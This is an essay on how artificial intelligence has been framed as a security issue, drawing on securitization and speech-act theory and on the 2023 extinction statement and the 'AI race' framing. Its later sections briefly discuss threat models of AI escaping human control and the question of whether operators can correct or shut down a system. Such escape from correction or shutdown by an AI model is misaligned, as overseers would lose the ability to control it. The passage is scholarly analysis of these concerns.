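# The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in International Relations

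## What securitization means

In international relations, securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. The financial practice of the same name, which turns loans into tradable securities, is unrelated. Ordinary ministries may handle a disease, a flow of migrants or a new technology for years before a government declares it a danger to the nation and claims powers it would not otherwise have. Securitization theory is an attempt to explain how that shift happens. According to Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, scholars have applied it mainly to migration, religion, the environment and health. Some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI).

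### Where the theory came from

The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War over what "security" should cover. Some wanted specialists to keep their focus on military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and environmental damage. Barry Buzan's book *People, States and Fear* had given the second camp a framework of five sectors in which insecurity could arise: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Ole Wæver, Buzan's colleague at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, saw merit in the framework but thought it didn't explain how an issue came to count as a security issue. Wæver's 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*, attacked the common assumptions that security threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better.

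Wæver gave a fuller statement in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). He argued that if security means the satisfaction of human needs, as the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg had proposed, then anything that can hurt a person is a potential security problem, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of problem from another. He kept the older, narrower meaning, in which security was the field where states challenged one another's sovereignty and a security problem was one that could overturn a country's political order. Such a problem has to come first, because a state that loses the contest will not be there to settle its other questions. War is the classic case, but economic or political pressure that could overturn the order in the same way would also be a security problem. The field can therefore extend beyond the military without including all of politics.

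An official who calls something a security problem both describes it and claims a special right to use whatever means will block it. Wæver drew on the philosophy of language to treat this claim as an act performed by speaking, like a promise. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) combined this account with the five sectors and offered a method for distinguishing securitization from ordinary politics. Other scholars came to call their approach the Copenhagen School.

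### From non-political to securitized

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed issues on a range, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes with quotations from their book. Non-political issues, which most politicians and most of the public ignore, are at one end. Politicized issues are in the middle. The term is neutral and refers to matters of public policy, on which governments must make decisions and spend money, and opponents can object under the usual rules. Securitized issues are at the other end, where somebody has successfully claimed that the usual rules are inadequate.

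Issues can also move back from emergency treatment to ordinary bargaining, which is called desecuritization. Wæver generally preferred this, and the 1995 text calls for "less security, more politics!" His preference came from Cold War Europe, where communist governments in the East regarded almost all contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. Calling a development a security matter gave them a pretext for acting against whoever had caused it. Western advocates of détente tried to remove some of the threats those governments used as an excuse, hoping they would then handle more of this contact as ordinary politics.

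### The parts of the process

The securitizing actor is the person or body that presents an issue as a threat to survival. This is usually a minister, a government or a military leadership, whose claims carry authority, though Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also counted lobbyists and pressure groups. The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection from that threat, and it must have a legitimate claim to survive. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the planet's climate.

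An existential threat endangers the survival of the referent object, which is whomever or whatever an actor claims to be protecting, as the kind of thing it is. It need not involve mass death. On Wæver's account, a state survives if it remains a sovereign unit, so a bloodless annexation would be an existential threat, while a terrible flood might not be. The standard for an existential threat therefore depends on the referent object.

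The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be the voting public, a parliament, or a small circle of political and military elites. Extraordinary measures bypass or suspend the rules that normally bind the actor. Examples include rule by emergency decree, the suspension of civil rights, and the use of force.

Baele and Thomson apply these parts to the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war" with the virus and called the coming measures necessary to protect citizens and national cohesion. Macron was the actor, the virus the threat, the nation and its people the referent objects, and French citizens the audience. The extraordinary measures in such cases were curfews and lockdowns and, in the United States, an order by President Donald Trump that had two cabinet secretaries coordinate the production of medical supplies.

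A speech like Macron's is, by itself, only a securitizing move, which is an attempt to present an issue as a threat to survival. The move succeeds when the relevant audience accepts it. Success depends partly on the speaker's standing and the setting, and it is never automatic. Wæver's most striking example of failure is the collapse of the communist governments in 1989. For decades they had been able to invoke "security" and restore order, but by 1989 the elites themselves had stopped believing, and nobody would invoke it when the final crisis came.

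Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a fairly low bar for how much acceptance a securitizing claim needs. It must resonate enough that emergency measures could be justified, but a government need not adopt them. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, find this vague because it gives no way to measure resonance. A change of policy could be a sign of success, but policies change by degrees, so two careful observers can agree on every speech and law in a case and still disagree about whether securitization took place.

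### Terrorism and road deaths

Theorists often compare terrorism with traffic. *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026) reports 5,582 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2025, including 57 in Western countries. *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (World Health Organization, 2026) reports that road crashes killed 1.16 million people in the same year, roughly 200 for each death from terrorism.

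Yet governments have treated terrorism as the emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, political leaders (the actors) presented it as a primary threat to whole societies (the referent objects). Enough of the public and the political class accepted this for governments to suspend civil rights, build large surveillance programmes and go to war. Road deaths stayed in the middle of the range, as a matter of ordinary politics handled through traffic laws and transport budgets. They were not neglected, though. By the WHO's figures, the global rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, although the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

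This comparison supports only the claim that the number of deaths does not by itself decide which issues people treat as matters of survival. It does not establish that terrorism is a minor danger, because nobody knows how many people would have died without the countermeasures, and a count of past deaths leaves out what attackers might do next. Nor does it establish that road safety should become an emergency. The two dangers also differ in kind. Wæver held that security has traditionally been a contest between wills, in which one side tries to force the other to submit, and a car crash, unlike a terrorist attack, involves no opponent who intends harm.

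### Constructed threats can be real

When securitization scholars say that threats are "constructed", they mean that an issue becomes a security matter through what people say, accept and do. A verdict is constructed in much the same way. A court must pronounce it under recognized rules, and it changes what the state may do to the defendant, but it does not settle whether the defendant committed the crime. Similarly, when Wæver writes that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", he is describing how an issue gets that status, which leaves open whether the danger is real.

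An issue's status as a security threat may not match the danger it poses. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open their review with the example of President George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held stocks of usable weapons of mass destruction. That securitizing move succeeded even though the stocks did not exist. Covid-19 was also successfully securitized, and the virus killed people regardless of what anybody said about it. Wæver argued against treating environmental damage as a security issue, while granting that a threat nobody intends is no less serious for that. He objected that talk of security evokes threat and defence and gives the leading role to the state, which may be a poor way to deal with pollution.

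A person can therefore think a danger is real and still oppose securitizing it. But critics of the Copenhagen School have argued that the climate crisis is grave enough to need securitization, and Rita Floyd has proposed criteria for when securitizing an issue would be morally right. Stefan Elbe's work on HIV/AIDS describes a trade-off. Treating the disease as a security issue raised its priority and released money, but it also favoured national responses over international cooperation and moved the work towards military and intelligence bodies with the power to override patients' civil liberties. Securitization theory is useful for noticing such effects, but judging whether the benefits outweighed the harms depends on how dangerous the disease is, which is a medical question. Similarly, calling AI "securitized" describes how people treat it, and establishing whether it is in fact dangerous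 requires separate evidence.

### Speech or routine

Scholars disagree about where securitization mostly takes place. Some locate it in exceptional moments of speech, an approach that Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the logic of exception. On this view, a security statement depends on conventions to work. A speaker with the necessary standing must use a recognized form, built around a threat to survival, and this opens the way to emergency action. The approach is attractive because it draws a fairly sharp line between security and the rest of politics. But McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, considers the framework too narrow because it covers only the speech of dominant actors, the moment at which they intervene, and the naming of threats. Bourbeau adds that it makes securitization all or nothing, which leaves out a slow build-up over years.

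Other scholars start from the social setting, asking which audience matters and what it already believes. In 2003, for example, Prime Minister Tony Blair won Parliament's vote on invading Iraq without winning over the public. The Paris School, whose central figure is Didier Bigo, moves further from speech and studies the daily work of police, border guards, intelligence services and the companies that serve them. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) argues that these professionals often need no language of emergency, because their routines and technologies already sort people into the safe and the suspect. Linking a migration database to a police database can do this before any minister gives a speech. Bourbeau reverses the earlier complaint, objecting that a theory of routine has trouble explaining sudden change, and adds that it gives little guidance on which routines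 count as security. Bourbeau would use both approaches, since a speech may start a process that routines then sustain, or may come late and justify what agencies were already doing. That seems right, so a lack of dramatic speeches is weak evidence that securitization has not occurred.

The empirical evidence for securitization theory is thinner than the volume of writing suggests. In *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*, Baele and Jalea (2023) examined 171 articles from 15 leading journals and classed 89 as mainly theoretical and only 10 as mainly empirical. Of the 82 with some empirical content, 48 used an identifiable method, and 13 explained it fully. The sample leaves out books and specialist regional journals, where case studies are more common, so it probably makes the evidence look thinner than it is. Six journals historically based at European universities published 78% of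 the articles. This European concentration matters when comparing political systems, because the theory assumes an audience that can refuse and ordinary rules that a government can break. Critics doubt that either assumption holds well beyond liberal democracies, though Juha Vuori, writing on China, has argued that the theory can still apply there if both concepts are adapted.

### Why AI is a hard case

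AI fits the theory awkwardly because it is several things at once. States use it in their armies and intelligence services, and a rival's AI fits the classic pattern of one will opposing another. It is also a commercial product, more comparable to the car, which governments regulate through ordinary politics such as consumer law, liability and competition policy. And some people regard AI as a danger to humanity whoever owns it (scholars speak of macrosecuritization when the referent object is larger than a state). A government may therefore describe AI as both the threat and the means of defence in the same speech, and may want to restrain the firms it relies on to stay ahead. The third view raises a further difficulty because people disagree about whether an AI system could develop anything like a hostile will, whereas terrorists plainly have hostile intentions and polluted rivers plainly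 do not.

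## How a statement turns AI into a security issue

Wæver drew on the British philosopher John L. Austin, whose lectures appeared in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*, for the idea that people can turn something into a security issue through speech. Austin pointed out that many sentences do more than describe. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, for example, the two people acquire new rights and duties. Securitization theorists disagree about how far security statements work this way and how much depends on the listeners. The answer affects what researchers should look for when a president or the head of an AI laboratory calls AI a danger to survival.

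### Warning and persuading

Austin separated what a speaker does in saying something from what the speaker brings about by saying it. When a lifeguard shouts "Rip current!" at a swimmer, the lifeguard performs the illocutionary act of warning her. Shared conventions make the shout a warning even if she ignores it. The shout may also frighten her or bring her back to shore, but these are perlocutionary effects, which no convention can guarantee. Vuori (2011), in *How to Do Security with Words*, a doctoral thesis on security speech in China, points out that it makes no sense to say "I convince you that you should do this". Saying "I warn you", by contrast, does give a warning.

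Felicity conditions are the requirements for performing a speech act properly. There must be an accepted procedure, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. If a passer-by pronounces a couple married, the act misfires and the couple is not married. Austin also required suitable thoughts and intentions, but an act without them still takes effect. A promise made in bad faith is still a promise, though Austin calls it an abuse.

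Facilitating conditions make an act more likely to succeed but don't determine what kind of act it is. The swimmer is more likely to heed the lifeguard if someone drowned on that beach last week. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde used the term for both following the grammar of security and holding a position from which to speak. Holger Stritzel, another securitization scholar, objected that Wæver had confused facilitating conditions with felicity conditions. To keep the two distinct, Vuori proposes calling facilitating conditions "facilitation and impediment factors". One of his examples is the Doomsday Clock, which a group of atomic scientists introduced in 1947. Hands close to midnight convey urgency and approaching doom, but they can also move back, which conveys a way out. The clock helps a warning succeed only among people who already know what it stands for.

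### New rights and duties

In a later article, *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) argues that a security statement can change what people are permitted, entitled or obliged to do. He draws on the philosopher John Searle, who held that social facts come about when people accept that "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed slip of paper counts as money in a given country, so whoever holds it can buy things with it. Similarly, once an issue counts as a security matter, somebody gains powers over it. If a parliament accepted that a certain kind of AI system endangered the state, ministers might be permitted to keep documents secret, inspectors might be entitled to enter premises, and companies might be obliged to report what they were building.

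A minister who invokes national survival also becomes answerable for that claim. If listeners come to think the minister was insincere, they may assume insincerity the next time, so even a failed move can affect later ones. A single speech seldom changes an issue's status by itself, except where the law requires a precise form, as with a declaration of war.

Vuori concludes that scholars should study separately what a security statement does and whom it persuades, because the two questions need different methods. A careful reader can identify a warning or a request from the text and its setting, but needs other evidence, such as votes or opinion surveys, to find out whether it frightened or convinced anyone. Vuori also treats whether the resulting policy does any good as a separate question, since a government may win every power it asks for and still make things worse. A change in behaviour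 can't serve as the test of securitization either, because governments sometimes act against a threat without securitizing it and sometimes securitize without acting.

### How much the audience does

Thierry Balzacq, the leading critic of this approach, holds that it reduces securitization to the speaker's act and gives the audience no role. As Vuori sets out the criticism, Balzacq regards securitization as a strategic effort to persuade people. Its outcome depends on the circumstances, on what the listeners already believe and feel, and on how much power each side has. Balzacq also sees a contradiction in Wæver's account, which holds both that saying "security" is enough to make something a security issue and that the effect on listeners matters. Stritzel also looks beyond the statement itself, to the analogies available in a society and the established positions of power from which people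 speak.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies this view to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. According to the paper, an attempt to turn commercial AI into a matter of national survival succeeds only if credible elites make it and publics, legislatures or other stakeholders accept it and tolerate the response. Success is harder when abstract security talk doesn't match what professionals see in their own work. For example, an engineer who knows AI as an office tool may not recognize the technology a minister describes.

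Vuori replies that Wæver never left out the audience, since he always held that listeners decide whether a move succeeds. Vuori also argues that an illocutionary act with a strategic purpose is still an illocutionary act, just as a promise made to reassure someone is still a promise. Nor do speakers invoke security only to persuade, since a government may want silence or obedience from people it has no hope of convincing. Finally, he argues that there is no natural limit to what counts as context. If a theory had to include all of it, no two cases would be comparable, and if context produced securitization by itself, no speaker would be responsible for it. Vuori does give context a role, because the same words can perform different acts in different settings, but he thinks the details belong in the study of each case.

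Vuori is right to separate the two questions, though they are less separate than he suggests. He grants that the new powers work only when other people recognize them, so a text can show what a speaker attempted and became committed to, but not that anybody's rights changed. Part of the dispute is about what Austin called uptake, the listener's part in completing an act. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, notes that scholars variously take uptake to mean hearing the words, understanding them or agreeing with them, and that Wæver requires agreement for a securitizing move to succeed. If uptake means agreement, the audience's response is already part of the act, and much of Balzacq's complaint no longer applies. If it means only hearing or understanding, a speaker can complete the act of warning without persuading anyone.

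### A claim, a warning and one further act

A securitizing move usually takes more than one speech act. In his 2011 thesis, Vuori breaks it down into a claim that something endangers a valued object, a warning of what will happen if nobody acts, and a third act that depends on the speaker's purpose. Wæver's original theory covered only speakers who want approval for what they are about to do. Vuori distinguishes five purposes so that the theory can also apply to countries that are not democracies, a scheme he began developing in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008). His examples in the table below all come from outside China.

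| Purpose | Further act | Speaker and listeners | Effect sought | Vuori's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an issue on the agenda | Urging or proposing | People without the power to act, addressing those who have it | Agreement to take up the issue | Atomic scientists on the bomb, 1947 |
| Justifying future acts | Requesting acceptance | Decision-makers, addressing those who judge their legitimacy | Legitimacy | President George W. Bush, 12 September 2001 |
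| Deterring | Declaring | A formal authority, addressing the source of the threat | Intimidation | UN Security Council on terrorism, 2001 |
| Control | Requiring | A formal authority, addressing those under it | Obedience | NATO's use of its collective defence clause, 2001 |
| Justifying past acts | Explaining | Decision-makers, addressing those who judge their legitimacy | Legitimacy | Prime Minister Tony Blair on Iraq, 2004 |

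The acts may come in a different order and be spread over several documents. Each has its own conditions. A speaker should have grounds for a claim, and it should not already be obvious to the listeners. A warning concerns something that would be bad for the listeners and is not inevitable. Urging makes sense only if the listeners can do what the speaker wants and would not obviously have done it unprompted.

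The 1947 statement by the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein led, shows how the parts fit together. The scientists claimed that atomic bombs could now be made cheaply and in large numbers, that the bombs would become more destructive, that no military defence against them existed or was likely, and that other nations could discover the secret themselves. They warned that preparing for atomic war would ruin the social order and that fighting one would destroy civilization. They urged international control of atomic energy and, ultimately, an end to war. An editorial in the same issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explained that the United States would have to place its atomic research and industry under an international authority and give up its veto. This was an extraordinary measure for a country that then had the only atomic bombs in the world.

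### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a long list of signatories. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, treat narratives of existential risk from AI in general as securitizing moves, and this statement is probably the best-known example.

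The speakers are the Center and the signatories, who numbered more than 350 at publication, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership.

The signatories claim that AI could cause extinction. Their sentence assumes this without asserting it (see the next section), but the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) makes the claim explicit by quoting the organization's director, Dan Hendrycks, that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence". Neither text offers evidence for the claim, so readers have to rely on the signatories' reputations. In 1947, the scientists' part in developing the atomic bomb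 likewise served as proof that they knew what it could do. The parallel is imperfect, because the bomb had already destroyed two cities, whereas the AI systems in question did not yet exist. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took the danger seriously in 2023, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

The warning easily meets Vuori's conditions. Extinction would be bad for every listener, and talk of mitigating a risk implies that the outcome is not fixed. The referent object is humanity, though the word does not appear. The signatories urge action with the phrase "should be a global priority", but they do not say whom they are urging. The press release mentions the AI industry and governments around the world. Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, reports that Hendrycks also told a journalist that the public "deserves to know what the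 stakes are". The atomic scientists likewise addressed the public in the hope of influencing policy.

The statement does not call for an extraordinary measure. Making something a priority means giving it attention, staff and money, which governments do every year in their budgets. The comparison with nuclear war and pandemics may suggest something stronger, but governments have met both with treaties and vaccination programmes as well as emergency powers. In the press release, Hendrycks calls for guardrails, new institutions and as much effort as the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war, but he does not propose breaking any rules. Others had already gone further. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reports that Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter two months earlier seeking a pause in AI development. A pause is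 not extraordinary in itself, since companies could agree to one voluntarily, but it would be if a government imposed it by setting aside the rules that normally limit its power over lawful research.

Whether the 2023 statement counts as securitization therefore depends on how strictly the term is defined. The statement presents AI as a threat to survival, gives that threat priority and urges action, which in Vuori's scheme is enough for a securitizing move that puts an issue on the agenda. If securitization also requires a demand to break the rules, the statement is at most a partial move. The organizers' stated aims fit the agenda-setting reading. In the preamble, they wrote that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts share the concern. In their announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to bring the risk further into the "overton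 window", the range of ideas that people can raise in politics without seeming absurd. These aims are as much about making AI risk a political issue as about securitizing it. The statement's brevity probably helped as well, because people who would have disagreed about a pause or a treaty could sign the same sentence.

The press coverage illustrates Austin's distinction. The sentence does not contain the word "warn", but reporters immediately recognized it as a warning, as in DW's headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). A Popular Science headline called it a "doomsday warning" but suggested that it might be hype. The headline writer recognized the warning but was not persuaded by it.

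Some critics went further and suspected a marketing ploy. In Austin's terms, an insincere warning is an "abuse", like a promise made in bad faith, but it still counts as a warning. Insincerity also wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a person can give a true warning for selfish reasons.

### The same words from someone in office

A statement can serve another purpose when someone else repeats it. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* traces the extinction warning into official speech. The earlier government documents it cites, from the United States in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021, do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the open letter. The Center for AI Safety could only urge others to act, but von der Leyen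 led the body that proposes European laws. When she repeated the warning, it could also help to justify future acts, which is the second purpose in the table. AlgorithmWatch regards this as a success for the industry's strategy. The timing shows that the wording passed from the letter to a senior official, but not what the signatories wanted or whether the Commission would have ignored the risk without them.

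The nearest AI example of Vuori's control category is President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order has the form of a requirement because it directs people under the president's authority. It fits the category only partly, however, because its language conveys little alarm. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) finds that the order's language is mainly about managing future risks and does not portray AI as an immediate threat.

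Hypothetical cases can show how the remaining two purposes would apply to AI. A government would be using security talk to deter if it declared that any AI-run attack on its power grid endangered the nation, hoping to discourage potential attackers. It would be justifying a past act if it seized a company's data centre and afterwards explained that the danger had left no time to ask a court. In both cases, an analyst would have to look at who was speaking, to whom, and when to determine the statement's purpose.

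### Who can sound the alarm

Governments have the clearest standing to speak about security because they can attach legal consequences to what they say. Scientists can't do that, but they can make a claim more credible. Laboratory heads are in an odder position because they urge others to act on something they partly control themselves. The atomic scientists had also helped create the danger they described, but by 1947 the government made the decisions about it. A chief executive who signs a warning about AI can still decide what the company builds next. The warning may still be true, but listeners can fairly ask what the executive is doing about the danger.

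Some critics think that talk of extinction gives technology executives their dominance in policy debates. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the executives' prominence more likely comes from the power and money they already had, and that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating them now. This is plausible, but that power also helps explain why the press treats some people's fears as news and dismisses others as complaints, which is a reason to ask who is missing from the debate.

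Research methods can hide people who tried to raise an alarm and were ignored. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They chose texts that came through established institutional channels, from speakers with the authority or influence to shape public debate. They found that the technical organizations tended to speak of a threat to all humanity. Their selection suits a study of influential speech, but it cannot capture failed attempts to raise an alarm. Vuori's agenda-setting category extends the theory to speakers outside government, but even they need enough social standing for someone to listen.

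Bertrand argues that this exclusion is built into securitization theory. She identifies three ways in which the subaltern, a term from postcolonial studies that she uses broadly for people pushed to the margins of society, fail to make a security claim. In locutionary silencing, they cannot speak at all, or cannot speak safely. In illocutionary disablement, they speak, but because of prevailing assumptions, listeners do not recognize their warning as a warning. In illocutionary frustration, which Bertrand adds herself, listeners understand the attempt but withhold the agreement it needs to succeed. One study she cites concerns the trafficking of women in Central Asia. The women had almost no public voice, and terrorism and drug smuggling filled the security agenda instead.

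Bertrand's categories fit some of the objections to the 2023 statement, although she was not writing about AI. The critics in Popular Science pointed to exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. A worker who labels disturbing images for an AI company might stay silent because of a confidentiality agreement. Another might say publicly that the work is destroying her health, but officials might hear only a dispute about working conditions. A third might convince officials that she is describing a threat to her survival, but not that it belongs on a security agenda. The first worker needs legal protection, the second needs listeners who can recognize a warning from someone like her, and the third has to win an argument. These differences don't show whose danger is greater, since people can be wrong about a threat whether or not anyone listens to them.

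Bertrand warns that well-meaning intellectuals who try to help silenced people be heard often end up speaking for them instead, leaving them with no say in how others describe the danger or what should follow from it. The Center for AI Safety acknowledged the harms that AI was already causing and called it crucial to address them. But anyone who warns on behalf of humanity also speaks for billions of people whom nobody consulted, including those who would have named a different threat.

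## What security talk about AI takes for granted

The people who signed the 2023 extinction statement asserted that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They took for granted that the risk exists, much as someone who says "My brother is late" takes for granted that she has a brother. Philosophers and linguists call such an unstated assumption a presupposition. People who call for security measures on AI rely on many presuppositions, which matter because listeners seldom debate a claim that nobody has stated.

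### Telling presuppositions from other kinds of meaning

The usual test for what a sentence takes for granted is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and see which assumptions remain. "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority" and "Should reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority?" both still take the risk for granted. Two further tests put the sentence after "if" or "maybe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) advises trying several tests, because some inferences pass one and fail another. For example, "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" does not.

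Some words trigger presuppositions. "The" usually signals that something exists, "stop" that an activity was already happening, and "know" that a claim is true. "Other" is a less obvious trigger. When the signatories placed AI "alongside other societal-scale risks", they took for granted that extinction from AI is a risk on that scale.

An assertion, by contrast, is what a speaker openly puts forward for listeners to accept or reject. An ordinary implication, or entailment, must be true if the sentence is true, but it disappears when someone denies the sentence. "Hackers shut down the power grid" implies that the grid stopped working, but "Hackers did not shut down the power grid" does not. An implicature is a looser implication that the speaker can take back. Someone who says "Most AI laboratories test their models" suggests that some do not, but can add "in fact, they all do". A speaker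 cannot sensibly take back something the sentence takes for granted in the same way, as in "My brother is late, but I have no brother".

Framing works through emphasis, comparison and choice of words. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes people think of treaties and inspectors, while comparing it to electricity makes them think of power companies and safety standards. The denial test can't detect framing, because a comparison can steer people's thinking even if everything it presupposes is true.

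### How listeners fill the gaps

In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) describes presupposing as something speakers do. To presuppose something is to treat it as common ground, the background information that the people in a conversation take themselves to share. In one of his examples, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob may not have known that Alice has a sister, but he is unlikely to ask for proof. He adds this fact to what he knows about her.

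In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, David Lewis (1979) named this adjustment accommodation. If someone says something that requires a presupposition and nobody objects, the presupposition comes into existence, within limits. Lewis described a similar rule for permission, in which an action becomes permissible when a person with control over another says that it is. An official security statement can involve both rules. A minister who says "The emergency allows us to inspect private laboratories" relies on listeners to take for granted that there is an emergency. If they also recognize the minister's authority, the inspections become permissible.

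Experiments offer some support for the idea that people accept presuppositions without noticing them. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed students a film of a car journey and asked some of them how fast the car was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later, about 17% of these students said they had seen one, compared with under 3% of students whose question had not mentioned a barn. But nobody had a reason to dispute the barn, and the comparison does not show whether a plain statement would have misled fewer people. The experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites measure how quickly people process presuppositions, not how carefully they examine them. None of these experiments establishes that presupposed claims about AI go unexamined in a political argument.

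Accommodation may also fail there. It works well only when the new information is uncontroversial and fits what listeners already think. Bob accepts the mention of a sister but would probably question the mention of a pet crocodile. Similarly, when an official mentions "the AI race", an audience that already worries about China may accept that there is one, while an audience that doesn't may challenge the claim. Listeners can also go along with a presupposition without believing it, since, as Stalnaker notes, common ground may include assumptions and even shared pretences. A witness before a legislature might answer a question about how to win the race while doubting that there is one.

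### "Winning the AI race"

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The title is not a full sentence that can be denied or questioned, so the table uses "The United States will win the AI race" to test four ideas that readers may take from the title.

| Idea | What happens under the tests | Kind of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| There is a race | It survives in "The United States will not win the AI race" and in "Will the United States win the AI race?" | Presupposition |
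| The race has an end | The question suggests a point at which somebody could have won, but an "arms race" needs no finishing line | Doubtful; it depends on the sense of "race" |
| Only one side wins | It follows from the original sentence, but the denial leaves room for a draw | Implication |
| Speed decides the result | "The United States will win the AI race by going slowly" is surprising but not contradictory | Framing |

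Only the first idea is clearly a presupposition. The plan's introduction also states it openly, saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and readers can dispute that like any other assertion. But people who repeat only the title pass on the idea without the argument for it.

There is good evidence for some kind of race. American laboratories compete with one another and with Chinese ones, and governments want their own countries to lead. It is less clear that this is a security race. Anton Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, suggests that the contest between the United States and China may be closer to the commercial rivalry between Huawei and Apple than to the military one between Lockheed Martin and the Chinese aircraft maker Chengdu. The assumption that there is a security race can also become truer as people accept it. In September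 2023 Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, told the United Nations that the starting gun had been fired on a global race. A government that believes this has a reason to speed up its own AI development, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

Talk of winning the AI race for good assumes that the race can end. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and the competition intensified. The best argument that the AI race could end is that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lead that nobody could close, but whether that would happen is an open question about the technology.

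The idea of a single winner has a similar weakness. The economist Carlota Perez argues that technological revolutions start in a core country and spread from there, while other places fall behind. This supports the view that early leaders gain a great deal, but not that everyone else gets nothing. Phones, computers and the internet made some countries and companies much richer than others without producing one winner.

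Speed matters in a market where customers move to the best product, but less where a failure would be disastrous. Leicht points out that military systems have to be more reliable than commercial ones. Speed might even be a handicap. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, envisages great powers threatening to sabotage one another's most destabilizing AI projects. If governments behaved that way, a country that pulled far ahead would become a target.

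### Losing control

The March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026). Someone who answers "no" still accepts that "we" have control to lose. They also accept that further development would put it at risk, because the question is only whether to take that risk.

The idea that "we" control civilization is doubtful. Governments, companies and voters each control parts of it, and many people control very little. Leggett, whom Bareis and colleagues discuss, argues that a corporate market machine already manipulates individuals better than any human could. It is easier to defend and test the narrower presupposition that the people who run an AI system can currently correct it or shut it down. Researchers can examine how a particular system behaves when its operators try to do either,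 without deciding who controls civilization.

### Studies of hidden assumptions

Several scholars have looked for such assumptions in larger bodies of writing. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

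Many papers measured AI against human abilities, often using games and benchmarks. Many also cited consciousness, sentience or autonomy in explaining how AI would escape control, and tended to assume that machines would acquire these qualities. Numerical forecasts were common. One paper put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5% and assumed that such a system would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that physical and resource limits would slow the growth of machine intelligence. Any such limits have not yet stopped AI from improving quickly, but Thorstad is right that a forecast of runaway growth has to take them into account.

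Most of these are hidden assumptions in a looser sense than the linguistic one. A forecast may depend on a steady supply of chips even if no sentence in the paper presupposes it. The review is useful for finding such gaps, but its search terms included "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which favour papers with alarming themes. The reviewers also use words such as "many" instead of counting how often the patterns occur. They acknowledge that the two databases miss some views in the field, and much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. They conclude that the predicted futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. That goes further than their evidence, because an assumption that a paper leaves undefended may still be true.

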